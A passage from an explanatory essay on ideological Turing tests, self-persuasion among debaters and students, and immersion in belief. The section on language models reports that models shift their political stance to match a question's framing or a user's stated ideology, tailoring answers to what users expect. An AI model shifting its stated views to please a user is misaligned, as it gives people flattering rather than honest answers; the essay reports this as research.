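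|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents | Supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |

Brand and colleagues conclude that mutual understanding is high, though they admit that a reader could call the same pass rates a failure. The averages are probably a better guide than the pass rates. Imitations scored lower than genuine reasons in all six cases, but the gap was only 0.03 points when vegans imitated non-vegans, compared with 0.75 when vaccine opponents imitated supporters. The vaccine dispute is the only one in which one side was clearly worse than the other at imitating its opponents.

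The pass rates depend heavily on the pass mark. Non-vegans were lukewarm about every argument, including those from their own side, so the relative mark for imitating them was 4 ("neither agree nor disagree"), compared with 6 for imitating vegans. A vegan could therefore pass with a reason that left non-vegans indifferent.

People who passed also thought better of their opponents, as Brand and colleagues had predicted. On veganism, 70% of those who passed by the absolute mark disagreed that the other side was immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. By the relative mark, the figures were 58% and 56%. Most of the gap under the absolute mark probably reflects which side people were on, because non-vegans passed by that mark far more often than vegans did and have less reason to think the other side immoral. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant,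 compared with 38% of those who failed.

People who spent more time studying the topic or discussing it with people who disagreed were no more likely to pass. On veganism, by the absolute mark, those who did more of either passed less often. This is a problem for Mill, who thought that people come to know the other side by hearing from it. But the researchers only asked how often people read about the topic or discussed it, so listening to a vegan podcast every week counted as much as visiting a cattle farmer every week.

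### Why another study found straw men

Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, ran a similar game and came to the opposite conclusion. He offered partisans a reward for describing the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the American health care law of 2010, and used language-processing software to compare their descriptions with what the other side wrote. Partisans were not good at describing their opponents' arguments. Those who knew more about politics described their own side's arguments better, but not the other side's.

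The two American studies drew opposite conclusions from similar results. In both, people had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations, and software detected differences that people missed. Mastroianni and his colleagues relied on the human readers' judgments and concluded that the parties understand each other. Yeomans relied more on the software and concluded that they don't. If fluency means satisfying those who hold a view, the human judgments are the relevant test, but they are weaker evidence if the judges accept almost anything.

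Yeomans found that imitations were less extreme than genuine arguments, which is not what most people mean by a straw man. Moderate reasons are easy to agree with, so raters who score agreement, as in the British study, will probably reward a bland imitation. But software that compares the imitation with genuine arguments will count the blandness as an error.

Before anyone rated the reasons, Brand and colleagues put them into the first person and took out insults. One writer had said that refusers are "idiots" who think the vaccine will make them magnetic or put trackers in them, but raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". The editing was necessary to keep raters from knowing who had written what, but it also removed the contempt that would have given many writers away in a live conversation. Mastroianni and his colleagues discarded a few unusable statements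 and left the rest unedited.

Length matters as well. Nobody can tell whether the sentence "I am a Republican" is sincere, as one of Mastroianni's readers objected, and a paragraph may not be much harder to fake. The Klan questioned Stallworth over many phone calls, but these American and British writers never had to answer a question. Mastroianni agrees that 1,000 words or live questioning might expose the fakers, though he suspects that questioning might also make real partisans look suspicious. Some views may also be harder to fake than others. Most people have heard why vegans don't eat meat, but fewer could say what conservatives disliked about a complicated insurance law.

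In a well-known study of how partisans misunderstand each other, *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt had more than 2,000 Americans answer questions about moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity, either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. People knew which side cared more about each concern, but they exaggerated the differences, misjudging their own side as well as the other. Liberals were the least accurate, contrary to what Krugman would expect.

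This is compatible with the imitation studies, because predicting a group's average answer is a different skill from speaking as one of its members. Someone who underestimates how much conservatives care about fairness can still write 100 convincing words about taxes and guns. Mastroianni also distrusts surveys of this kind because some people use them to express dislike, and because researchers tend to ask questions where they expect large errors.

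### Language models as candidates and judges

Mastroianni and his colleagues collected their statements before ChatGPT existed, and anyone repeating the study online would now have to make sure that the writers had not used a chatbot. In May 2024 they gave GPT-4 the readers' instructions and 48 statements to judge, and it accepted even more fakes than people had, including a crude parody of a transgender Democrat in Oregon. Newer models might do better.

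No one seems to have published an ideological Turing test with language models as the candidates. Models can pass for people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, judges who talked to a person and a model at the same time picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. But the evidence on whether models can pass for members of a political party is indirect.

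*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models shifted their political stance to match the wording of a question. On a five-point scale, they moved by an average of 0.74 points when the question used one side's terms in place of the other's, and by 1.14 points when it took one side's premises for granted. They also shifted towards a user who had stated an ideology. In an ideological Turing test, judges reveal their own side in nearly every question, so such a model would shift towards the answers they expect. It might pass as a conservative for that reason alone, without a stable idea of what conservatives think.

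A language model's refusal to state some extreme positions would also count against it, because a candidate who won't say what real members of a group say is easy to catch. *POW* (2025) mapped the most extreme positions that 28 models would state. A tendency towards moderation would count against a model too. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models tend towards moderate positions unless a prompt assigns them a political identity, and concludes, after testing six models, that researchers should be careful about using them to simulate human political judgement. Yeomans's human imitators were too moderate as well.

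### Passing without understanding

The economist Noah Smith thought that people could also pass the test without understanding the view. On his blog Noahpinion, he compared the test with the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Smith argued that a political doctrine has only so many questions and approved answers, so a person can memorise them. As an example, he copied an answer about the Austrian economists' axiom "Humans act" from the Mises Institute's website. He had no idea what it meant, but he was fairly sure that with a little rewording it would fool a follower of Austrian economics.

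Smith's real-life example was Alan Sokal, a physicist who in 1996 got a cultural studies journal to publish an article of deliberate nonsense. It is not a very good example. Several of Smith's readers recalled the editors saying they would have rejected the paper from a humanities scholar and accepted it because a physicist had written it. If so, Sokal passed for a friendly outsider rather than a member of the field.

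Smith's objection is strong against written tests, because someone who only has to produce three reasons or 100 words can do it from memory. It is weaker against the test Caplan proposed, because a judge with an hour can ask how the doctrine applies to something that happened yesterday, and no website will have the answer ready. One of Smith's readers compared this with mathematics exams, where definitions and practice problems are no longer enough once the professor changes the question. Collins's argument with the director of LIGO was closer to that kind of exam. If someone could answer new questions correctly for an hour, it would be hard to say what he had failed to understand.

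Smith also disliked how people use the idea. He said that hardly anybody runs the test, so the phrase mostly serves as a taunt, and that people who use it are asking their opponents to adopt their terminology and premises before the argument starts. He thought debates go better when people argue on their own terms. He agreed that trying to understand one's opponents is good, and he did not object if people found the test useful motivation for this.

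In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), the philosopher Michael Hannon argues instead that political discussion is valuable because it helps citizens understand one another's perspectives, and that this understanding is worth having even if it brings nobody closer to the truth. The writer who called vaccine refusers idiots knew what some of them believed, and a few of them might have agreed with his edited sentence, but he was still far from understanding why a person might be afraid. Current tests can't detect this failure, and perhaps only a conversation could.

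### What a fluent dissenter proves

Caplan argued that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it correctly and still disagree with it, and more likely if people who can explain it almost always accept it. He gave free trade as an example of the second case. He acknowledged that the rule is imperfect, especially for very idiosyncratic views.

Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose that 70% of people who become fluent in a true view accept it, and that 40% of people who become fluent in a false view accept it. Then 30% reject the true view and 60% reject the false one. If one fluent person rejects a view, its odds of being true change by a factor of

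P(reject | true) / P(reject | false) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A view that started at even odds now has a one in three chance of being true. A fluent person who accepts it changes the odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If ten fluent people judge independently, and seven accept the view while three reject it, the combined factor is

1.75⁷ × 0.5³ ≈ 6.3

so the view comes out well ahead despite its three dissenters. With these numbers it gains support whenever more than about 55% of fluent people accept it. A single fluent dissenter therefore means little to someone who doesn't know how many others there are and what they think.

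The calculation assumes that the two rates describe everyone who becomes fluent, and that people's opinion of the view does not affect whether they persevere. Neither is likely. Some people learn a view in order to refute it, and would reject it whether or not it was true. If they make up half of those who become fluent, the chance that a fluent person rejects the view is 0.65 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Learning that one fluent person rejects the view then lowers its probability only from 50% to about 45%.

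People also give up before they become fluent in a view. Suppose 1,000 people start studying a false view, and 400 of them come to accept it and keep going. Three-quarters of the other 600 get bored or annoyed and stop before they are fluent, which leaves 150 fluent dissenters. Of the 550 fluent people, 73% accept the view, slightly more than the 70% expected for a true one. Something like this could happen with any doctrine that takes years to learn. Free trade may be an example, since students who think economics is nonsense do not usually finish a degree in it.

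In some places nearly everyone learns the view as a child. Almost everyone who could reason fluently about Zande witchcraft believed in it, because almost all of them were Azande. By Caplan's rule, their agreement would be strong evidence that witches exist, and the only evidence against would be the disbelief of one visiting anthropologist. The rule works only if fluent people reach their opinions independently, and people in the same community rarely do.

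Former believers know a view from the inside and left it anyway, but counting them can mislead, because most people who join a small group will have come from a large one, whatever the merits of either. One of Caplan's readers thought that almost every libertarian had been persuaded out of some other position. Suppose a population has 950 non-libertarians and 50 libertarians, and 2% of the first group and 20% of the second change their minds. Then 19 people become libertarians and 10 stop, so converts outnumber deserters almost two to one, although libertarians were ten times as likely to leave.

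To apply Caplan's rule properly, someone would have to know why each person started to learn the view and what became of them, including those who stopped. It would be simpler to choose the learners at random. Few people would agree to study socialism or Austrian economics for a year because of a coin toss, but competitive debaters routinely let a coin toss decide which side they will argue for an afternoon.

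## Debaters assigned to the side they reject: whether arguing a view changes the arguer

Competitive debaters do not choose their side, so if their beliefs move towards whichever side they are assigned, the merits of the case cannot be the whole reason. Psychologists call this self-persuasion and have found it in the laboratory since the 1950s. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell somebody that a dull task had been enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the task nearly two points higher on an eleven-point scale than a control group did, while students paid $20 rated it less than half a point higher.

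In 1995 Linda Babcock and her colleagues gave pairs of people the papers from a mock lawsuit and had each person negotiate for one side. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the papers disagreed about a fair settlement by about $26,000 more than pairs who learned them afterwards. A 2019 replication found an effect roughly half as large. The effect could also be much weaker among people who argue for a living or as a hobby, because laboratory researchers choose topics on which people can easily persuade themselves and journals prefer striking results.

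### Four tournaments

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this question at four international debating competitions, the first two in person in Munich and Rotterdam and the other two online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions, such as whether to break up large technology companies. In each round the organisers assigned sides at random and gave everyone 15 minutes to prepare, without looking anything up, for a debate of about an hour. Debaters completed surveys before they knew any of the motions, after they had finished preparing, and after the debate but before the judges announced the result.

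The surveys measured three things. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters first estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, which, if true, would help one side. They also estimated the probability that teams proposing the motion would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms, which separated confidence in the case from confidence in themselves. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement.

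The first two answers could win a prize. If a debater reports a probability r, from 0 to 1, and the statement turns out true (R = 1) or false (R = 0), her chance of winning is

1 − (R − r)²

Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true has a 76% chance of winning if she says 60%, but only a 67% chance if she says 90%. A debater who only pretended to believe her side's facts would therefore earn less on average than if she answered honestly.

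Before they knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers about the facts. After preparing, they differed:

| Gap between the two sides | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts (0–100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the case (0–100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donation (nine possible steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

These figures are gaps between the two sides, so the average debater probably moved about half as far. A debater who would have called a convenient fact 50% likely might call it 53% or 54% likely after preparing to use it. The gaps in belief and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in donations after preparing was too small to distinguish from chance. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth of what Schwardmann and colleagues calculated for the laboratory studies.

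An earlier version, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), covered only the two in-person tournaments, where the debaters' donations also shifted. The online debaters' donations did not shift before they debated. These debaters may have rushed the donation question, which came last and was the most complicated, but the result also suggests that beliefs about facts change more readily than what people will give money to.

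The effect varied a lot by motion. On whether to use private military companies against terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was three times the average. On whether to seize empty homes during a housing shortage, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Hardly any motion produced a sizeable gap on all three measures, so an experiment on a single topic is a poor guide to the general effect.

### An hour of hearing the other side

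Schwardmann and colleagues begin with Mill's remark that in most great controversies each side was right in its own claims and wrong to reject its opponent's. Mill thought each side needed little more than to add the other's views to its own. A debate should help with that, because by the end both sides have heard the same arguments.

The debates did not clearly bring the two sides' views back together. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed slightly and the gap in confidence widened slightly, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction.

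At the online tournaments, debaters could think of 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 after it. The share of arguments that favoured their own side fell from 57% to 54.5%. They knew more of the opposing case but still favoured their own side about as much as before.

The gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters seemed to shrink, from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 afterwards. Debating reinforced the side people had drawn rather than their politics, and many had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues regard the fall as clear, but it is only about one and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually require two.

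On the second day of the online tournaments, debaters answered the first survey's factual questions again. The gap was still 80% of its size after the debates, although everyone had argued at least one other motion in between. The researchers could not contact the debaters later, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week.

Debaters with more than the median number of years in the activity showed less than half the gap in factual beliefs that newer ones did, but just as large a gap in confidence. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect, even though the bias then cost a debater about €2 per question on average. The online adjudicators, many of them former debaters, predicted the bias and overestimated it for factual beliefs, so knowing about it evidently does not stop people from having it.

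The bias seems to arise partly from preparation. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and apparently judged the case as if they had searched both sides equally. This lopsided search accounts for an estimated 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. Debaters whose beliefs already matched their side also scored slightly higher with the judges, though the evidence for that is weak. If that result holds up, debaters have some reason not to resist the bias.

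These results support Cohen's worry. The sides were assigned at random, so the debaters' lean towards their own side cannot be explained by its being the better one. But the gap does not show which debaters changed their views. Those who already agreed with their side may have become surer of it, while those who disagreed may not have changed at all.

### Students paid to seem authentic

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan ran an experiment with 203 students on arguing against one's own opinions. The students rated their agreement with statements on six issues, including abortion, affirmative action and aid to Ukraine, and came to a laboratory a week or two later. They had to hold an opinion on at least one issue and be willing to discuss it. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to defend their own side and half to defend the opposite side.

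Of the students, 151 debated in pairs by typed chat for 25 minutes. They had about 25 minutes to prepare and could use any source, including chatbots. The other 52 each wrote an essay of about 300 words. Other students in the same session then read the results, chose the most persuasive arguments and tried to spot the pretenders. Writers and debaters earned $24, plus another $24 if most judges found their performance both persuasive and authentic.

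The researchers called this an ideological Turing test. But the judges were whichever students were in the room, whether or not they held the view, so seeming authentic to them meant less than it would have in Caplan's chat room.

The students rated their opinions again immediately afterwards and in a follow-up about two to six weeks later. They also rated their feelings towards people on each side of the issue from cold to warm. The table gives the average change since the first survey, in standard deviations. For opinion, a positive number means movement towards the other side, or at least towards the middle, and for feelings it means more warmth towards the side the student liked less.

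| Students who... | Opinion, straight after | Opinion, follow-up | Feelings, straight after | Feelings, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the other side (25) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Wrote for their own side (27) | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Debated for the other side (75) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Debated for their own side (76) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The paper's summary gives 0.51 for the first change in opinion among debaters on the other side, but its results and tables give 0.61.

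The students who argued for their own side are the comparison group, and without them the first column would be misleading. Somebody who ticks "strongly agree" can afterwards only stay there or move towards the other side. If she was feeling unusually fierce on the day of the first survey, she will probably drift back without any help from an experiment. The effect of arguing the opposite view is therefore

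(change among those who argued the other side) − (change among those who argued their own)

and the researchers' estimates of it, with 95% ranges, are these:

| Effect of arguing the other side | Straight after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, writing | 0.78 (0.37 to 1.19) | 0.78 (0.27 to 1.29) |
| Opinion, debate | 0.42 (0.18 to 0.66) | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.50) |
| Feelings, writing | 0.55 (0.05 to 1.06) | −0.15 (−0.84 to 0.53) |
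| Feelings, debate | 0.11 (−0.18 to 0.39) | 0.21 (−0.13 to 0.56) |

Students who argued for the side they rejected moved towards it, whether they wrote or debated. By the follow-up, only the writers still clearly differed from their comparison group. Only 118 of the 203 students answered that survey, so the evidence for a lasting effect of writing comes from 13 people who wrote for the other side and 14 who wrote for their own.

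Among debaters the gap had narrowed, partly because those who defended their own side had also drifted towards the other. Unlike the solitary writers, they had heard the opposing case from a partner. The researchers say they paired each pretender with a sincere debater who had started with the same opinion. If so, the sincere debaters heard the opposing case from somebody who did not believe it. Mill thought this was not enough, but it may have moved them a little.

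### Writing or debating

The researchers conclude that writing reduces dislike only briefly, while debate reduces it for weeks, because at the follow-up warmth was reliably above its starting point among debaters who had argued the other side but not among the writers. But warmth also rose a little among debaters who had defended their own side, and the difference between the two groups of debaters was never distinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to think that arguing the other side reduces people's dislike of their opponents more than simply taking part in a debate does.

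Students were not randomly assigned to write or debate. The debates took place in autumn 2023 and the writing in autumn 2024, during a presidential election campaign. The two groups were similar in age, politics and starting opinions, but changes in the news between the two autumns could explain any difference between writing and debating. The comparison between arguing one's own side and arguing the other is sounder, because sides were assigned at random within each session.

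Students who argued convincingly did not reliably change their minds more than others. Judges found about half the students authentic. Straight after the exercise, the views of students judged both authentic and persuasive had moved 0.28 standard deviations less than those of the rest. At the follow-up, the views of students judged authentic had moved 0.31 more, though the range for that estimate included zero. But these figures include students who defended their own side, and judging them authentic only meant correctly believing them. The researchers tried to estimate the effect separately for each group, but the samples were too small to give stable results. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who impersonate the other side well move further than people who do it badly.

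The effects on opinion are larger than those at the tournaments, where the same kind of comparison gave about 0.26 for facts and 0.05 for donations before the debate. There are several possible reasons. Every few weeks, experienced debaters argue for things they reject, and they may have learned to discount such arguments, at least for facts. The Michigan researchers also recruited only students willing to discuss the issue, and 60% were liberals, so the sample contained few of the people hardest to persuade.

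A more worrying reason is that the Michigan students had no money at stake when they reported their opinions, whereas the tournament debaters did when they stated a belief or chose a charity. Having just spent 50 minutes on the other side's case, a student may have ticked a milder box to seem open-minded or consistent with what she had said. The follow-up weakens this objection, since the temptation should fade, but very few writers answered it.

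It is hard to say how many students changed sides. On the five-point scale, a student who went from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" counted as moving, as did one who crossed to "agree". Right after writing for the other side, 68% had moved toward it, and at the follow-up 46% were still closer to it than at first. Some of these students may have become less extreme without giving up their view. That would be a modest result in terms of conversion, though it might be enough to calm an argument.

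### Imagining the opponent

*Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (Catapano, Tormala and Rucker, 2019) found in three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people that participants changed their views less when they imagined a particular person who held the opposing view. The experiments built on an established technique in which people list reasons for a view they reject. In an example Tormala gave for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, someone who opposes stricter gun laws would be asked to think why such laws might be reasonable.

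Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) describes an experiment in which 484 politically active Reddit users rated universal health care from 0 to 100 and prepared to debate it with a 22-year-old man from Ohio with opposing politics, whom the researchers had invented. Some listed reasons why a person might take the other side. Others pictured the man's life and feelings and listed reasons why he might take it. Those who only listed reasons moved 1.52 points on average, while those who also pictured the man moved 0.39.

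In the second experiment, 1,200 people considered universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Those who only listed reasons moved 5.51 points, and those who imagined people of the opposite politics moved 1.72. Those who imagined people who shared their politics but disagreed with them about basic income moved further than either group.

The researchers attribute this to a conflict of values. A conservative who looks for reasons to support basic income may find one he likes, such as that a single payment would need fewer officials than the present welfare system. If he imagines a socialist's reasons, he will probably write about redistribution, which reminds him why he rejects socialism. The ratings support this explanation only weakly. On a seven-point scale of how well the reasons fitted their own values, the two groups in the health care experiment averaged 3.53 and 3.27. The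 result for people who imagined a like-minded dissenter is better evidence, because the explanation predicts that the problem should disappear there. But it does not explain why they moved furthest, and Rucker could only guess that people dislike being at odds with their own side.

The instructions may also have changed the task. Someone asked why a young man in Ohio wants free health care might answer that he can't afford insurance, which explains his opinion but doesn't give anyone else a reason to share it. People who only listed reasons for the policy were more likely to produce arguments.

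In these experiments, imagining an opponent reduced people's movement toward the other side, but on average they still ended up slightly closer to it. The title of the press summary and some of the researchers' own language suggest instead that imagining an opponent backfires. The movements were small. If answers on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of about 30, which is common for political questions, 5.5 points would be less than a fifth of it.

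These results are awkward for ideological Turing tests, because a candidate passes by giving believers' own reasons, which may be the ones least likely to persuade her. A case for the opposing view built on her own values might change her mind more but sound wrong to believers. The Michigan students changed their views a good deal even though the researchers were paying them to sound authentic. However, their judges did not have to be believers, so an argument that suited a student's own values could still win the bonus.

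*Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people judge that person accurately. Participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies and predict their spouses' preferences, and some were told to put themselves in the other person's place. Most people expected this to help. It did not consistently improve their accuracy and if anything slightly reduced it, though it made them less likely to assume that others thought as they did.

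In the last experiment, people who could ask the other person about their opinions became more accurate, while those who only imagined those opinions did not. Imagination can reorganise what somebody already knows about another person, but it adds no new information. Kuhn had to rely on it because no Aristotelians were left to ask, whereas Evans-Pritchard could ask his neighbours.

### Reading the other side

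Most people encounter opposing views by reading them or watching them on television, without arguing for them or imagining the people who hold them. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated Twitter account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, though that change could have been due to chance.

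In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy randomly offered tens of thousands of American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. People offered outlets from the other side came to dislike the opposing party somewhat less, but their political opinions did not detectably change.

The two findings do not contradict each other, because Bail measured opinions and the change Levy found was in dislike. On opinions, Bail found hardening among Republicans and Levy found no change. The material also differed. Politicians often post to rally their own supporters, and a Republican who reads a Democrat's posts every day may mostly find things that annoy him. News reports, even slanted ones, contain information that people on both sides can use.

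Later experiments have mostly failed to find the hardening that Bail reported. In a study published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw more from the other side, but neither their opinions nor their dislike of opponents changed measurably. The intervention was mild, though, since they still saw plenty of like-minded content and nobody asked them to pay attention to the rest.

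David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a stronger intervention in September 2020, when they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. The viewers learned things that Fox had covered little, and some of their opinions moderated. When the payments stopped they went back to Fox, and most of the changes had disappeared about two months later. This fits Cohen's worry about company rather well, since viewers' opinions shifted with the channel both times they switched. Mill's admirers could reply that a month of television is a poor substitute for learning a view from people who hold it.

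### Direction and duration

| What people did | Opinions or beliefs | Dislike of the other side | Last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued a randomly assigned side at a tournament | Moved slightly towards it | Not measured | Next day |
| Wrote for the side they rejected | Moved towards it, by a large amount in a small sample | Fell, then returned | 2–6 weeks |
| Debated for the side they rejected | Moved towards it, less clearly later | No clear effect of the side argued | 2–6 weeks |
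| Listed reasons for the other side | Moved slightly towards it | Not reported | Same session |
| Imagined an opponent's reasons | Moved less than with reasons alone | Not reported | Same session |
| Followed opposing accounts for a month | Republicans moved away | Not the main measure | End of the month |
| Subscribed to opposing news | No detectable change | Fell slightly | About two months |
| Watched an opposing channel for pay | Moved towards it, then mostly back | Not the main measure | About two months after |

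People move towards a view most reliably when they have to build the case for it themselves. When they only receive the case, the effect depends on who presents it, and there may be none. The Michigan writers are the best evidence that the change can outlast the exercise, but it would take a repeat with several hundred writers to show whether that result is real. Dislike and opinion can also change separately. Levy's subscribers came to dislike their opponents less without agreeing with them more, and the Michigan writers still held their milder opinions at the follow-up, after their warmer feelings had gone.

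Tournament organisers could also test Mill's expectation against Cohen's worry by repeating a motion on the second day with the sides reversed, so that each debater prepared both cases. Schwardmann and colleagues' survey could measure the result almost unchanged, if there were enough different facts to ask about on each day.

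## London magicians and a blogger who converted: whether immersion can mislead

Tournament debaters spend an afternoon on a side they reject, whereas Tanya Luhrmann, an American anthropologist working on her doctorate at Cambridge, spent almost every night for fourteen months in the early 1980s with Londoners who called themselves magicians. *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft by Tania Lurhmann*, a review in International Times of her book about them, describes how she joined in rituals, made ceremonial clothing, gave tarot readings and later analysed her own experiences as data. Strange History (2015) notes that she kept some critical distance and never became a believer. Her book, *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989), tries to explain how others came to believe. Stanford Department of Anthropology's summary of the book describes them as educated, middle-class and often very intelligent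 former sceptics.

### Interpretive drift

Most of the magicians joined a group out of curiosity, many after a childhood of fantasy novels, rather than because they had examined the case for magic and found it convincing. They came to believe in it later, through what Luhrmann called interpretive drift, a slow and often unacknowledged shift in how people interpret events as they take part in a practice.

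Beginners first learned what to notice. The groups taught them a system of correspondences in which water, for instance, goes with emotion and with the cups in a tarot pack. After a ritual they looked out for events that matched it. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a group performs a ritual about water, and that twenty ordinary events would seem to fit, from a leaking tap to a dream about the sea. If each has a 10% chance of happening in a given week, the chance that a member meets at least one of them is

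1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so most weeks will bring a success whether or not magic works. When nothing happened, magicians could say that they had performed the ritual badly, much as the Azande excused their oracle.

Practice also changed what people felt. Magicians meditated and pictured scenes in detail, day after day, and the images became more vivid. Some felt a force moving through them during rituals. They had no reason to doubt that they felt it, and they had been using the language of magic all evening to talk about such things.

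The magicians worked out justifications last, usually because an outsider had asked. Some told Luhrmann that magic was simply real. Others said that it was true on another plane, where ordinary tests do not apply, that all truth is relative, or that magic was a myth worth living by even if it was false. These answers let people carry on without settling whether the rituals did anything.

Luhrmann had such experiences too. She has described reading a magician's book on the train to London and feeling a hot, exhilarating power run through her. Then she saw smoke coming from her bag, where one of her bicycle lamps was melting. Another time, after reading a novel about Arthurian Britain, she woke early and saw six druids beckoning at her window. They vanished when she jumped out of bed.

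She explained frankly why she did not convert. Inside the circle she sometimes wanted to say that a ritual had worked, but saying so would have put her credibility and career at risk, and she could record each such moment as a finding about magicians. She drew a different conclusion from the magicians' about similar experiences, partly because she had more to lose by believing. This suggests that the experiences did not settle whether magic works, which is awkward for the magicians. It is a little awkward for her too, because the risk to her career was no better as evidence about magic than a vivid image would be.

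The book is still weak evidence about how often drift happens. Luhrmann did not measure anyone's beliefs before they joined, and people who found the rituals silly had presumably stopped coming. Later scholars of Paganism also complained that she was condescending about the magicians' beliefs. She has since tested one part of the process by randomly assigning more than a hundred American Christians to different exercises for half an hour a day over a month. Those who prayed by imagining scenes from the Gospels reported more vivid mental images and more unusual sensory experiences afterwards than those who listened to lectures about the Gospels. Practice can therefore produce the experiences, but the participants already believed, so the experiment does not show that practice produces belief.

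### Leah Libresco's tests and conversion

Leah Libresco grew up in an atheist household on Long Island and graduated from Yale in 2011 (Salai, 2015). She described her blog, Unequally Yoked, as a geeky atheist's fights with her Catholic boyfriend. In 2011 she used it to run an ideological Turing test in which atheists and Christians answered the same questions twice, once honestly and once pretending to be on the other side.

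In the atheist-round results on Patheos, 71% of the 1,133 atheist judges thought Libresco was an atheist. That made her the most convincing of the real atheists, but three Christians posing as atheists did better, at 94%, 87% and 80%. In the Christian round, Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* puts her second. She and one sincere Christian were the only entrants whose average score was between "lean Christian" and "Christian". That round had only 93 judges, so each percentage could easily be off by nine points and her second place is approximate. Still, a year before she converted, Christians found her more convincing than nearly all the sincere Christians who took part.

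Despite her score, Libresco had doubts about the test. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* she blames the Christians' success on her own boring questions, which made atheists easy to imitate. One Catholic did well because the judges assumed that no Christian would enjoy a particular webcomic. She asked stranger questions the next year, and several atheists accused each other of being fakes. Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012) reports that the top three in the 2012 Christian round were all sincere Christians. Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) adds that judges grew tired and dropped out, so later entries had far fewer readers, and that Libresco hoped to replace the essays with live chats.

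She announced her conversion on 18 June 2012 (Catholic News Agency, 2012), and Patheos' *An Atheist's Conversion and Last Blog Post* reprints most of her account. Friends had been telling her for years that her philosophy was inconsistent. She conceded that her own system was a patchwork and that parts of Catholicism matched the moral beliefs she was surest of, but she would not adopt a view she thought false just because it was consistent. Much of the evidence for Christianity seemed compelling to her only if she already assumed some kind of god. Meanwhile, the moral philosophers she found most helpful, such as MacIntyre, kept turning out to be Catholic converts.

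She wrote that the change came when she discovered she already believed the moral law was "some kind of Person, as well as Truth". She and a friend then prayed the night office, the Church's prayer for the end of the day. First Things' *Athiest Catholic Illustrates Human Exceptionalism* (2012) quotes a CNN interview in which she said she was most certain of a duty to a morality outside ourselves, a belief she could not prove but would not let go of.

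Her story fits MacIntyre's account, since her old view had failed by her own standards and she found in a rival tradition a statement of what she had half believed. But her argument does not establish Catholicism in particular. In Big Think's *My Questions for Leah Libresco*, a critic asked why someone who thinks that morality is a person should become a Catholic rather than a deist, a Quaker or a Unitarian, since Catholicism adds a long list of factual claims. Her announcement says only that one religion seemed the most promising way to reach the person she took morality to be. She had a Catholic boyfriend and had been reading Catholic philosophers, and nothing in her account suggests that Quakers had a similar chance to persuade her.

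Her case shows that an atheist can pass for a Christian and later become one, but not that passing contributed to her conversion. Her boyfriend, her friends and the philosophers could also have influenced her, and she had chosen to spend years arguing with Catholics. The case is also famous because she converted. A blogger who ran the same tests and remained an atheist would not have been on CNN. It would help to know whether any of the Christians who imitated atheists so well later lost their faith, but nobody seems to have asked them.

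### Pascal's advice

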